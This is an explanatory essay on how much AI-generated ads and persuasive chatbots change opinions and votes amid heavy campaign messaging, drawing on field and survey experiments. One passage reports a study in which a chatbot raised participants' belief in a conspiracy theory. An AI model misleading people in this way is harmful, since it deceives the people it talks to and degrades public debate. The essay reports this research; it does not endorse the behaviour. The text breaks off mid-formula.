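# How Much AI-Generated Content Adds to Persuasion in Crowded Information Environments

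## What marginal impact means and how it is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. Campaigns, interest groups and covert influence operations use generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, to make static advertisements, posts and videos, which are the same for everyone who sees them. They also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to hold conversations and answer each objection as it comes up. Both reach people who already receive more political messages during an election than they can attend to. Most of those messages change few votes in contested general elections, a finding political scientists call minimal effects.

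The marginal impact of AI is the difference it makes to an outcome, compared with what the same actors would have achieved without it. Evidence on its size is mixed. Controlled experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found chatbots more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the outsized effects many had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 sum, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The ads did not sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026).

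That verdict calls for caution because an election has no control group. James Talarico, one of the candidates targeted most by deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of a real person) in 2026, won his Senate race in Texas, but he might have won by more without them. The lack of a visible effect on results makes a very large effect unlikely, but a small one is entirely possible.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to AI's apparent weakness at persuasion in the real world than to the experiments. Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a median person and a median professional. But Linch counts the ability to get attention as part of persuasion, so a chatbot nobody talks to is a poor persuader by that definition. If attention is treated separately, the same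 facts may instead mean that AI is very persuasive in conversation but few people have those conversations.

Two rival accounts of what comes next use the idea of saturation, which means that people have already had their fill of messages, arguments or reasons to decide. In one account, saturation limits the harm. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that a message must win scarce attention before it can have any effect, and that any extra content during a campaign is "another drop in the ocean". They add that people who want false stories already find plenty of them, so a larger supply meets no unmet demand. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will relax limits on production, especially for actors with few resources, but that lasting change in public opinion at scale will remain difficult.

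On the other account, saturation makes things worse. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily, who worries more about bad actors dismissing genuine material as one more deepfake than about fabrications duping people. Researchers call this advantage for bad actors the liar's dividend. After the 2024 elections, NPR (2024) quoted an observer who described a polluted information ecosystem in which "people just started to give up". The Munich Security Conference judged AI's impact on the 2024 elections negligible but still expected greater disruption later.

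These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since one is mostly about opinions and votes and the other mostly about trust. More content could have little effect on opinions and votes but still affect trust a good deal. The accounts disagree about flooding, the idea that volume alone degrades public debate even if it persuades nobody. Simon and Altay reject this idea, arguing that most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, but they concede that flooding is a concern where people are unsure whom to trust. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many people are unsure.

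### Three senses of saturation

Writers use "saturation" for at least three conditions, and AI bears on each differently.

Crowded attention is the simplest reason an extra message may add little persuasion. A voter in a closely fought district gets a dozen campaign texts in a day and deletes most of them unread, even though the arguments in them might have been persuasive.

When a message repeats familiar arguments, the voter reads it but learns nothing from it. Someone who has followed a national dispute over immigration for ten years has heard the main points on both sides many times, so a well-written restatement gives them no new reason to change their mind.

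Settled opinions are another obstacle to persuasion. A lifelong party supporter may find an argument new and fairly good but still vote the same way.

The three often occur together in a presidential race, so people confuse them, but one can occur without the others. In the last week of a national campaign, for example, competition for attention is at its peak, yet few voters may know the arguments about a local ballot measure on sewer bonds or have a view on it. A message that reached them could have a large effect. Simon and Altay make a similar exception to their general scepticism for data voids, subjects on which little reliable information is available, although they see no reason why AI-made content should do better there than any other kind.

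Cheap AI-written messages don't reduce the competition for people's attention and probably increase it. A chatbot has a better chance when people already know the usual arguments, if it can offer facts that are new to them. That wouldn't show that it can change settled opinions, because success against one kind of saturation is poor evidence of success against another.

### The accounting formula

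Between the decision to send a message and any change in an outcome stand several quantities, and they multiply:

**impact = people targeted × share reached × take-up × effect per engaged person × share of the effect that lasts to the decision**

The share reached is the fraction of targeted people who are shown the message. Take-up is the fraction of those people who read it, reply to it or converse with it. The effect per engaged person is the average change among people who took the message in. The last factor accounts for decay, the fading of the effect between exposure and the moment it counts, such as polling day.

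Marginal impact is the product calculated for an actor with AI minus the product calculated for the same actor without it. Both calculations account for how rivals would respond.

The marginal impact of AI depends on what persuasion, if any, would have happened without it. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared each persuader with a control group that had chatted about a non-political topic. AI moved opinion by about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and elite debaters moved it by 8.3. A campaign that replaces debaters with AI therefore gains 4.6 points per conversation, while one that could never have afforded debaters gains the whole 13. Hackenburg and colleagues say that estimating the net effect on society from per-conversation effects requires knowing how often AI displaces other persuasion and how often it displaces nothing, which they leave to future work.

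Because the factors multiply, a loss in one can cancel a large gain in another. If the effect per engaged person triples but take-up falls to a third, the total effect doesn't change. This is the most likely reason for the gap between the experiments and the elections. A paid survey holds nearly every factor except the effect itself close to its maximum, because researchers recruit the participants, pay them to converse and ask for their opinions minutes later. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that sustained conversations, which had a median length of 14 minutes in their studies of opinion, are hard to reproduce outside that setting. When they contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained.

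Data on ordinary chatbot use give some idea of the other factors. Only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites this figure alongside evidence that people mostly ask chatbots factual questions and seldom ask whom to vote for. These habits limit only the persuasion that can happen when people consult chatbots themselves. A campaign can also send AI-generated messages to people who never open a chatbot, and those messages have their own reach and take-up.

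The formula also treats its factors as independent, although they are partly related. People who agree to argue with a campaign's chatbot differ from people who ignore it; they may be more curious, or already on the campaign's side. An average effect from a survey sample belongs in the formula only if the people who would engage in real life respond as the sample did, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. Similarly, if every campaign doubles its output, each message is likely to get less attention.

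The offset is the part of one side's effect that the other side's messages cancel. If two campaigns adopt equally good AI at the same time, each might move many voters without changing the margin, but either would have done worse if it alone had gone without. A campaign can therefore have a strong reason to buy AI even when the net effect on the result is near zero. Having AI before its rivals do, even briefly, would be worth more to a campaign than having it once everyone does.

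### Survey experiments and field experiments

Most of the evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a message. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than luck would produce, the message caused the difference. In a survey experiment, researchers show recruited participants a message or have them hold a conversation, then question them. In a field experiment, people meet the message in ordinary life, on their phones or at their doors, and researchers later measure the outcome through surveys or public records such as the list of who voted.

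The two designs usually measure different quantities. A survey experiment comes close to measuring the effect of taking in a message, because almost everyone in it does. A field experiment directly measures the effect of being assigned a message, averaged over everyone on the list, whether or not they read it. Suppose a campaign texts a random half of its voter list, 5% of those voters read the text, and support ends up 0.2 percentage points higher in that half. The effect of assignment is 0.2 points. If the text did nothing to people who ignored it, the effect among readers is 0.2 divided by 0.05, or 4 points. If one campaign reported the 4 and another with identical results reported the 0.2, the first would wrongly appear twenty times as persuasive.

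Low take-up also makes effects hard to detect. When support is near one half, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 2,500 people in each to have a good chance of finding a 4-point difference. If only one person in twenty reads the message, the difference shrinks to 0.2 points and each group needs about a million people. That is 400 times as many, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. This must be part of the reason there are so many survey experiments on AI persuasion and so few field experiments.

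Economists sometimes work back from the population to the individual with a measure called the persuasion rate, roughly the share of people who changed their behaviour among those whom the message reached and who were not going to act that way anyway. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, uses the version by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, with donating as the behaviour:

f = (y_t − y_c) / (r × (e_t − e_c)) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

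Here y_t and y_c are the shares of people who donate in the treated and untreated groups, e_t and e_c are the shares exposed, r is an assumed level of reach, and y_0 is the share who would donate without any treatment. The final term removes people who could not be persuaded because they were already going to give. With full reach the estimate is 0.94%, which is a lower bound. If the rhetoric reached only a tenth of the people it could have reached, the same data give an estimate of 9.45%.

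The same donations fit both figures, though one describes a weak message that everyone heard and the other a much stronger message that few heard. The total effect matters for judging an election, but the rate among people exposed matters more for judging what would happen if AI content reached a larger audience. That rate depends on how many people were exposed, which researchers often have to assume.

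### From opinion scales to votes

Studies in this literature commonly report effects in three units. A percentage point measures a change in the share of people, as when support rises from 48% to 49% of voters. A point on a 0 to 100 scale measures how far the average participant's agreement moved. Hackenburg and colleagues report their scale movements as "percentage points", a common practice that can lead readers to think a 13-point shift means 13 in every 100 voters changed their minds. The third unit, the standard deviation, measures a shift against the typical spread of answers. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. This allows comparison between studies with different scales, but the same movement looks larger in a sample whose members mostly agree with each other.

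A shift in opinion changes a person's vote only if it moves them past the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who goes from 20 to 33 is still opposed, but one who goes from 45 to 58 is now in favor. The number of people who change sides therefore depends on how many start near the midpoint. If opinions were spread evenly across the scale, a 5-point shift by everyone would move 5% of people past it. If only a tenth of people were between 40 and 60, spread evenly, the same shift would move 2.5%. If nearly everyone were at one end or the other, it would move almost nobody past the midpoint, even though the average would still rise by 5 points.

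Researchers can directly count how many people change sides, which is more useful for this purpose than measuring the average shift in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. These results cover only single policies, measured minutes after the conversation. A voter who changes position on one policy may still support the same candidate because of the candidate's party, record and other positions.

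### Persuasion and mobilisation

Persuasion changes which side a person is on. Mobilisation gets people who already agree to act on their views by voting, giving money, volunteering or sharing a video. In a race between two candidates, winning over someone who would have voted for the opponent changes the margin by two votes, while bringing out a supporter who would have stayed at home changes it by one. Mobilising messages rely on the settled opinions that hinder persuasion.

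An experiment that measures only opinions can miss mobilisation completely or give a misleading picture of it, so researchers who want to know whether AI brings people to the polls have to measure turnout. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which the fact-heavy conversations that moved opinion most did less to produce political action.

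Some AI advertising may have little to do with winning over voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* explicitly speculates that videos like those around Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles serve to spread among online influencers who already like the candidate. That can bring in donations, a national profile and followers, most of whom cannot vote in the city.

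## What field experiments on political campaigns found

Political scientists have run field experiments for more than two decades on what campaigns achieve without AI. In general elections, where candidates carry party labels, the voters a campaign contacts usually choose much the same candidates as the voters it doesn't contact.

### An average close to zero

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies of their own. The earlier experiments tested mail, phone calls, doorstep canvassing, leaflets, television and online ads in real US campaigns. Kalla and Broockman expressed each result in percentage points of vote share and, where they could, as the effect on people the campaign reached rather than on everyone on its list. Low contact rates therefore can't explain a small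 average effect, at least for canvassing and phone calls, but they could for mail, because researchers can't tell who read it.

Campaign contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that this contact persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. The results varied no more between studies than would be expected by chance. Trials that used precinct vote counts instead of surveys found an average effect of −0.02 points, so the result is probably not an artefact of what people tell pollsters.

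The average is precise largely because of one mail experiment, which supplies about 72% of the weight, judging by the intervals Kalla and Broockman report for the 29 estimates in this group. Without that experiment, the average would be about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. Zero would still be a reasonable guess, but an effect of one point would be hard to rule out.

Evidence on face-to-face contact was especially thin, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO labour federation, on nine studies of canvassing in 2015 and 2016. In the randomised trials, Working America first recruited voters by post to an online survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and delivered either a persuasive message or a placebo. Only people who had come to the door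 received the follow-up survey, so both groups consisted of people canvassers could reach. In the short persuasive conversation, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate the voter preferred, then described the candidates' records on that issue.

Four of these trials measured support within two months of the 2016 election. Their pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations, a drop in support of about a quarter of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about two points. Poor canvassing doesn't explain this result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in 2016. Replies from a rival campaign don't explain it either, because they could have cancelled the effect only if the rival had aimed them at the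 treated voters, and it had no way of knowing who those voters were.

These doorstep conversations are the form of ordinary campaigning closest to what a chatbot does. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers, but they tested policy questions and measured opinions minutes later. If a canvasser in October has roughly no effect on the vote for president, an AI that is more persuasive than canvassers on policy may also have roughly no effect on that vote.

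### When contact did change votes

Kalla and Broockman found effects in two circumstances. One was when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the result immediately. In three programmes, researchers also measured support again near election day and tested the same kind of contact late in the race. The figures are changes in support, in percentage points.

| Programme | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
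|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, race for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Only the effects in the first column differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The television ads, for Rick Perry in Texas, lost their effect within a week. Each late estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about two points, so the conclusion depends on the same pattern appearing three times. The pattern matters for the experiments with AI because most of them take place outside a live campaign and measure opinion immediately, and ordinary mail and television also appear effective under those conditions.

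The other circumstance was an unusual candidate combined with heavy spending on finding persuadable voters. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many of them didn't know that the Republican incumbent was not consistently pro-choice. The mailing moved support by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America ran an early trial of a flyer attacking the governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. The flyer won over Black voters but put off white ones, so the group changed its target list. In Ohio, it used an early trial to identify persuadable voters in the presidential race. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes, given how many studies found no effect.

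Kalla and Broockman are more upbeat in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a shorter piece for practitioners. They credit this kind of targeting with an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. However, the full article's evidence for the strategy comes from comparisons without random assignment, which need stronger assumptions. Even if the estimates are right, the gains came from knowing whom to approach, which took large surveys and trials. A language model lowers the cost of writing the message, which was already low.

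### How much one advertisement differs from another

Even if the average effect is near zero, a few messages could be very persuasive while many others are useless. AI might then help by finding or writing more of the persuasive ones. Two large sets of survey experiments provide evidence on this. They overstate an ad's effect in ordinary life, but they let researchers compare many ads under the same conditions.

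*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports 59 experiments run over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. About 34,000 people watched one or two of 49 real campaign ads, or a car insurance ad as a placebo. On average, the campaign ads moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The true effects on vote choice had an estimated standard deviation of about two percentage points across experiments. Attack ads were about as effective as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

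Coppock and colleagues also found no clear difference between the effects of ads in battleground states, where people see far more political advertising, and in the rest of the country. They take this as a hint that an extra ad may work just as well on people who have already seen many. The evidence for that is weak because the experiments were too small to settle the question. The estimated effect on vote choice was 1.7 points lower in battleground states, a difference more than twice the size of the average effect, with a standard error of 1 point.

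*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used a larger archive from Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns. It covered 146 experiments on 617 video ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. Swayable supplied every qualifying experiment it had run in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so nobody could have left out ads that failed to persuade voters. All the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

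The true effects had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, after a small correction in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. These are large relative to the average effects, so ads 50% more persuasive than average are quite common. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each ad for features such as tone, messenger, use of facts and emotional appeal, but found none that reliably made ads more persuasive. What worked in one type of election generally failed to work in another. Pushiness had the most consistent association, but with ratings of the candidate rather than vote choice.

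Without a formula for persuasive ads, a campaign has to make several and test them. AI makes the ads cheaper to produce, but each additional one adds less. If the ads' true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation half the size of the mean, and testing always identifies the winner, the best of ten ads will be about 1.8 times as persuasive as the average ad, and the best of a hundred about 2.3 times. Real tests don't always identify the best ad, so the actual gain would be smaller. More AI-written variants would help a campaign that already tests ten ads much less than one that now tests none.

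Testing ads also helps well-funded campaigns more. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns that pay $15,000 to make an ad and $2.50 for each test subject. A campaign with a $1 million budget gained about 1,600 votes by testing, while one with $5 million gained about 15,000. Cheaper production might narrow that gap, since $15,000 is a larger share of the smaller campaign's budget, but the larger campaign would still have more airtime for its winning ad.

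All of these survey effects are smaller in an actual election. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the effect in the field is about a hundredth of the effect in the survey, or 0.015 points compared with about 1.5. They derived this ratio from outside estimates of television ads' effects and did not test the same ads in both settings. They also assume that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion, which they acknowledge is untested.

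### Whole campaigns online

Most field experiments measure the effect of one more letter or visit. A pollster quoted in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared this to studying nutrition by giving one group a single potato chip. Many effects that are each too small to detect could add up over a campaign.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested a much larger dose of advertising. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media ads for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump in five battleground states. It selected voters whose support for Trump its models predicted to be mid-range, and randomly kept some of them out of the programme as a control group. The analysis covered about 1.7 million people in the treatment group and 288,000 in the control group. Facebook could match about 60% of the treatment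 group to accounts, and each matched person received an average of 754 ad impressions, at a cost of $4.46.

Average turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump, a difference of 0.7 points that only just reached statistical significance. Public records show who voted but not for whom, so the trial could not measure vote choice, which the ads were meant to change. The trial is good evidence against large effects on turnout, but it does not show whether the programme persuaded anyone who was going to vote anyway.

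Even this dose came on top of heavy political advertising. Acronym accounted for only 0.68% of spending on federal races on Facebook in those months, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach. With Meta's cooperation, the researchers replaced all political ads with non-political ones for random groups of users during the last six weeks before the 2020 election. Nearly 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users took part. Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week.

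Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of Trump or belief that the election was legitimate. This may be partly because only 26% of presidential ads tried to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. Campaigns showed most presidential ads to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already made up their minds.

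The effect on vote choice is less clear. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the Facebook ads gained the advertiser's side 2.0 net votes for every 100 people who saw them, counting a switch from one candidate to the other as two. The interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, so the data are also consistent with no effect. Campaigns spent about $1.40 per person on these ads, so the central estimate implies a low cost of about $70 per vote.

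A null average effect can also hide effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that much of the research on social media has this problem, and cites marketing studies in which targeted campaigns did much better than broad ones. Acronym's results give this argument some support, because the average change in turnout was near zero while the two groups of leaners moved in opposite directions, though each by less than half a percentage point. Allcott and colleagues looked for larger effects among undecided voters, among Black and Hispanic voters and among people likely to see the most ads, and found none on votes or turnout.

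### Television and the price of a vote

Studies of television advertising reach a more positive conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues cite an estimate by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw that television ads cost about $200 per vote gained and work mainly through persuasion rather than turnout. Hewitt and colleagues also report that the effects have not declined in recent elections. Allcott and colleagues cite a similar figure of $170 per vote from Spenkuch and Toniatti.

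These figures come from observational research, because candidates won't let anyone randomise a whole campaign's television buying. Researchers instead compare places with different amounts of advertising. Campaigns buy more ads where the race is close, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out, so a simple comparison is misleading. Researchers often address this by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where the voters are alike but the ads differ. Even so, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw concede "significant limitations to what we know" about televised ads, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*.

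The television results are consistent with an experimental average of zero. A field effect of 0.015 points lies well inside Kalla and Broockman's interval, and they had few television trials. Most of the disagreement comes from people judging the effect on different scales. A campaign that gains a vote for every $200 it spends cares about effects too small for any field experiment to detect.

The digital trials show how large this blind spot is. Allcott and colleagues converted their own result and several others into votes gained per 1,000 ad impressions. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors they report.

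| Election and ads | Votes per 1,000 impressions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020, all Facebook political ads | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.75 |
| US state legislature, 2012, Facebook | 0.89 | −0.6 to 2.4 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014, digital | 0.70 | −1.8 to 3.2 |
| Florida, US House, 2018, Facebook and Instagram | −0.38 | −16 to 15 |
| Berlin state election, 2016, Facebook and Google | 0.92 | −0.4 to 2.2 |
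| Mexican municipal elections, 2018, Facebook | 23.1 | −5 to 51 |

A thousand Facebook impressions cost about $25 in the 2020 study. At that price, an online ad needs to win only 0.15 votes per 1,000 impressions to match television's $170 per vote. Every interval in the table contains both 0.15 and zero, so the trials can't show whether online ads win votes as cheaply as television or win none.

The Florida trial shows how a precise null result can still miss a useful effect. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) rightly describe their estimate of the ads' effect on vote share as small and reasonably precise. But the ads were shown only about 1.1 million times. If they had worked as well as television ads, they would have won about 160 votes across more than 800 precincts, too few for the trial to detect.

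### From small to harmless

Campaign messages have small effects on average, but AI that makes them somewhat better could still do harm, mainly because elections are sometimes very close. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If 0.13% of the people a campaign contacts switch sides as a result, reaching about 207,000 more voters would have closed that gap. Coppock and colleagues make the same point about television, where small effects could decide a close race.

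If AI doubled the effect in Kalla and Broockman's best guess, a campaign would gain another 1,300 converts for every million people it reached, shifting the margin by 2,600 votes. A simple trial would need more than two million people in each group to detect a difference that small. An advantage of this size could therefore decide an occasional election and still go undetected in the research.

This argument assumes a real effect, but the evidence is also consistent with none. It also applies only to races that turn out to be nearly tied, where almost any other factor, such as the weather, could have been decisive too. Finally, both sides advertise. The Facebook ads mostly reached each party's own supporters, so even at the top of the interval, Trump's gain among Republicans would have offset much of Biden's gain among Democrats.

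Cost per contact also matters, because a tiny effect can be worth buying if it is cheap enough. At the prices that Hewitt and colleagues assume, making an ad takes $15,000 of a $5 million budget, or 0.3%, and most of the rest pays for showing it to people. Free AI-generated copy would therefore save such a campaign almost nothing. It matters more to someone who can't afford $15,000, or who spreads messages without paying for placement and so has to attract attention some other way.

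The average of zero also covers only one type of contest. In ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). For primaries they report 4.5 points and call the effect clear, although the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. The two most precise primary studies found only 0.4 and 1.4 points, so the average is probably too high. In a nonpartisan race for the North Carolina Supreme Court in 2016, flyers that canvassers left at the door raised support by about nine points, though some voters may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey.

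An extra three points would decide many ballot measures. If AI makes ordinary campaign messages more persuasive by a given proportion, that will matter far more in these contests than in a presidential race. These contests also get less news coverage and research, so a large effect might go unnoticed for longer.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, where campaigns spend unusually large sums and partisan loyalty is strong. Kalla and Broockman drew only on US elections, and the two sets of survey experiments tested only US ads. The Mexican estimate in the table is 66 times the one for the 2020 US presidential election, but it is too imprecise to show that advertising works better in Mexico or to justify applying the US average to countries with weaker parties and less advertising.

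## Why one more message does little in a crowded environment, and where this fails

Campaign contact changes almost no votes for president but about three in a hundred on ballot measures, and an explanation has to account for both. One more message might fail because voters never notice it, already know the argument, also hear the other side, or forget it by polling day. AI could do a lot about some of these obstacles but little about others.

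### Competition for attention

Suppose a voter receives 50 political messages in a day and reads five of them, more or less at random. A campaign that sent ten of the 50 can expect the voter to read one. If it uses AI to send 20 while the other campaigns send as many as before, it can expect the voter to read 1.7. If the other campaigns also double their output, the first campaign loses its advantage and can again expect the voter to read one, while the number of unread messages rises from 45 to 95.

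People often choose what to watch or read by its source. Simon and Altay argue that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have much more impact than a high-quality one shared by an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have authenticated it. AI can improve the video but not the reputation of the person posting it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. For mass persuasion, audience size can therefore matter more than the quality of the message.

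The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect, because survey experiments deliberately remove competing messages. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that experiments probably overstate the effects of campaigns because they isolate single elements from the "chaotic din of real-world politics". Their argument fits Hewitt and colleagues' estimate of a hundredfold gap between an ad's effect in a survey and in the field, although forgetting and rival ads must account for some of it.

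### Familiar arguments

A message that people read may still tell them nothing new. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2022) provides the most informative test. It measured the effects of more than 400 messages about the candidates in the 2020 presidential election. Voters knew much more about Donald Trump than about Joe Biden, and messages about Biden had much larger effects than messages about Trump.

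Voters did accept unflattering information about Trump. They rated him lower on the subject the message covered, but their overall opinion of him barely moved, presumably because it already rested on so much else. This is evidence against a rival explanation for small effects, that partisans simply refuse to believe anything that hurts their side, under which messages about either candidate should have done little. Most of the effect came from people moving towards the other party, rather than from wavering partisans returning to their own. Broockman and Kalla call the voters' behaviour only "quasi-Bayesian", because perfectly rational voters would have little reason to believe anything a campaign told them.

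They also found that specific, factual messages worked much better than vague ones, many of which came from real campaigns. Campaigns often assume that voters know things they don't. This is probably where AI can improve static messages most, since a language model can turn a politician's record into specific claims in seconds. It would help much less with a candidate whose record voters have heard about for years.

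The evidence on plain repetition is weaker. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed people a partisan news article about legalising marijuana in one week, the next week or both. They found no reliable sign that two articles did more than one, but the experiment was too small to tell. The interval for two Fox News articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, and they calculate that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of participants. In the earlier studies they review, a second exposure added either less than the first or nothing. So nobody knows how much more a chatbot would persuade people by raising the same subject every week.

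Repetition can also annoy people. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, varied how often people saw campaign ads against distracted driving over nearly two weeks. The ads made viewers think more about the messages but also resist them more, and anger rose with each further exposure. Attitudes didn't change, possibly because few people favoured distracted driving to begin with.

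### Rival messages

Rival messages can cancel out and keep an election result steady, but this is a poor explanation for null results in randomised trials, because rival ads usually reach the treatment and control groups alike. Rival messages can still weaken the effect in a trial by leaving everyone better informed and therefore harder to persuade.

Equal numbers of opposing messages don't necessarily cancel out either. In political science, a "frame" is a way of presenting an issue that stresses one consideration. For example, people may describe a hate group's rally as a question of free speech or of public safety. Chong and Druckman found in 2007 that strong frames beat weak ones when they compete, but not when people see them separately. Testing an argument alone would therefore understate how much a better argument helps in a contested race.

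*Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports a similar pattern when AI systems pass political arguments to one another. Competition reduced the survival of weak frames by 15 percentage points and of strong ones by 3, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The fidelity score of one weak frame, an argument for development, fell from 0.34 to 0.14. If people increasingly get political information from AI summaries, some arguments may lose most of their content before voters see them.

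A reply can undo much of a message's effect when it reaches the right person. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory, and a corrective debriefing then lowered it by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the researchers knew whom the chatbot had misled and could correct all of them. A campaign rarely knows who has talked to its opponent's chatbot, particularly if those conversations are private.

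### Decay

Some messages persuade people at first, but the effect fades. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the trial behind the Texas television figures in Kalla and Broockman's review. In January 2006, Governor Rick Perry's campaign randomly assigned when its ads began in 18 media markets and how heavily they ran on television, while pollsters surveyed voters every day.

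*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary of the trial by the research centre J-PAL, reports that the effect of television ads averaged 4.73 points in the weeks they ran and disappeared the week after. Radio ads had no significant effect. J-PAL calculates that the heaviest advertising cost less than $5 per voter persuaded, about a fortieth of the cost per vote in the election studies of television. The comparison is rough, but it shows how cheap persuasion can look when researchers measure it before it fades.

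Effects on policy opinions seem to last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects persisted for at least a month. Results were more uneven in the three experiments by Baum and colleagues. A Fox article moved opinion on marijuana by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.22 two weeks later, but participants had chosen another article to read in between. Two Fox articles against breaking up technology companies lost nearly all their effect within a week. An MSNBC video in favour of breaking them up raised the number of companies people wanted to break up by 0.49 at first and 0.23 a week later.

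Baum and colleagues suggest that persuasion fades fastest when people are likely to meet conflicting information in everyday life. If so, the fading is partly due to conflicting messages gradually offsetting the effect, and it will happen faster in a crowded campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a seventh of AI's effect on policy attitudes remained after about ten months, but this may be a poor guide to how long the effect of a conversation about a presidential candidate would last in October of an election year.

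Campaigns also face a timing problem because early messages lose their effect before the vote, while late ones reach people who already have most of the information they will use. AI could make it affordable to start early and keep sending messages, but that would work only if repeated contact maintains the effect, a question Baum and colleagues found too expensive to answer.

### A model of belief updating

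A simple model shows how much difference saturation could make. Treat a voter's opinion as a weighted average of a starting view and the claims in every message received since. Suppose the starting view weighs as much as ten messages, and the voter has received n equally informative messages. The next message then closes this share of the gap between the voter's opinion and its claim:

**share of the gap closed = 1 / (10 + n + 1)**

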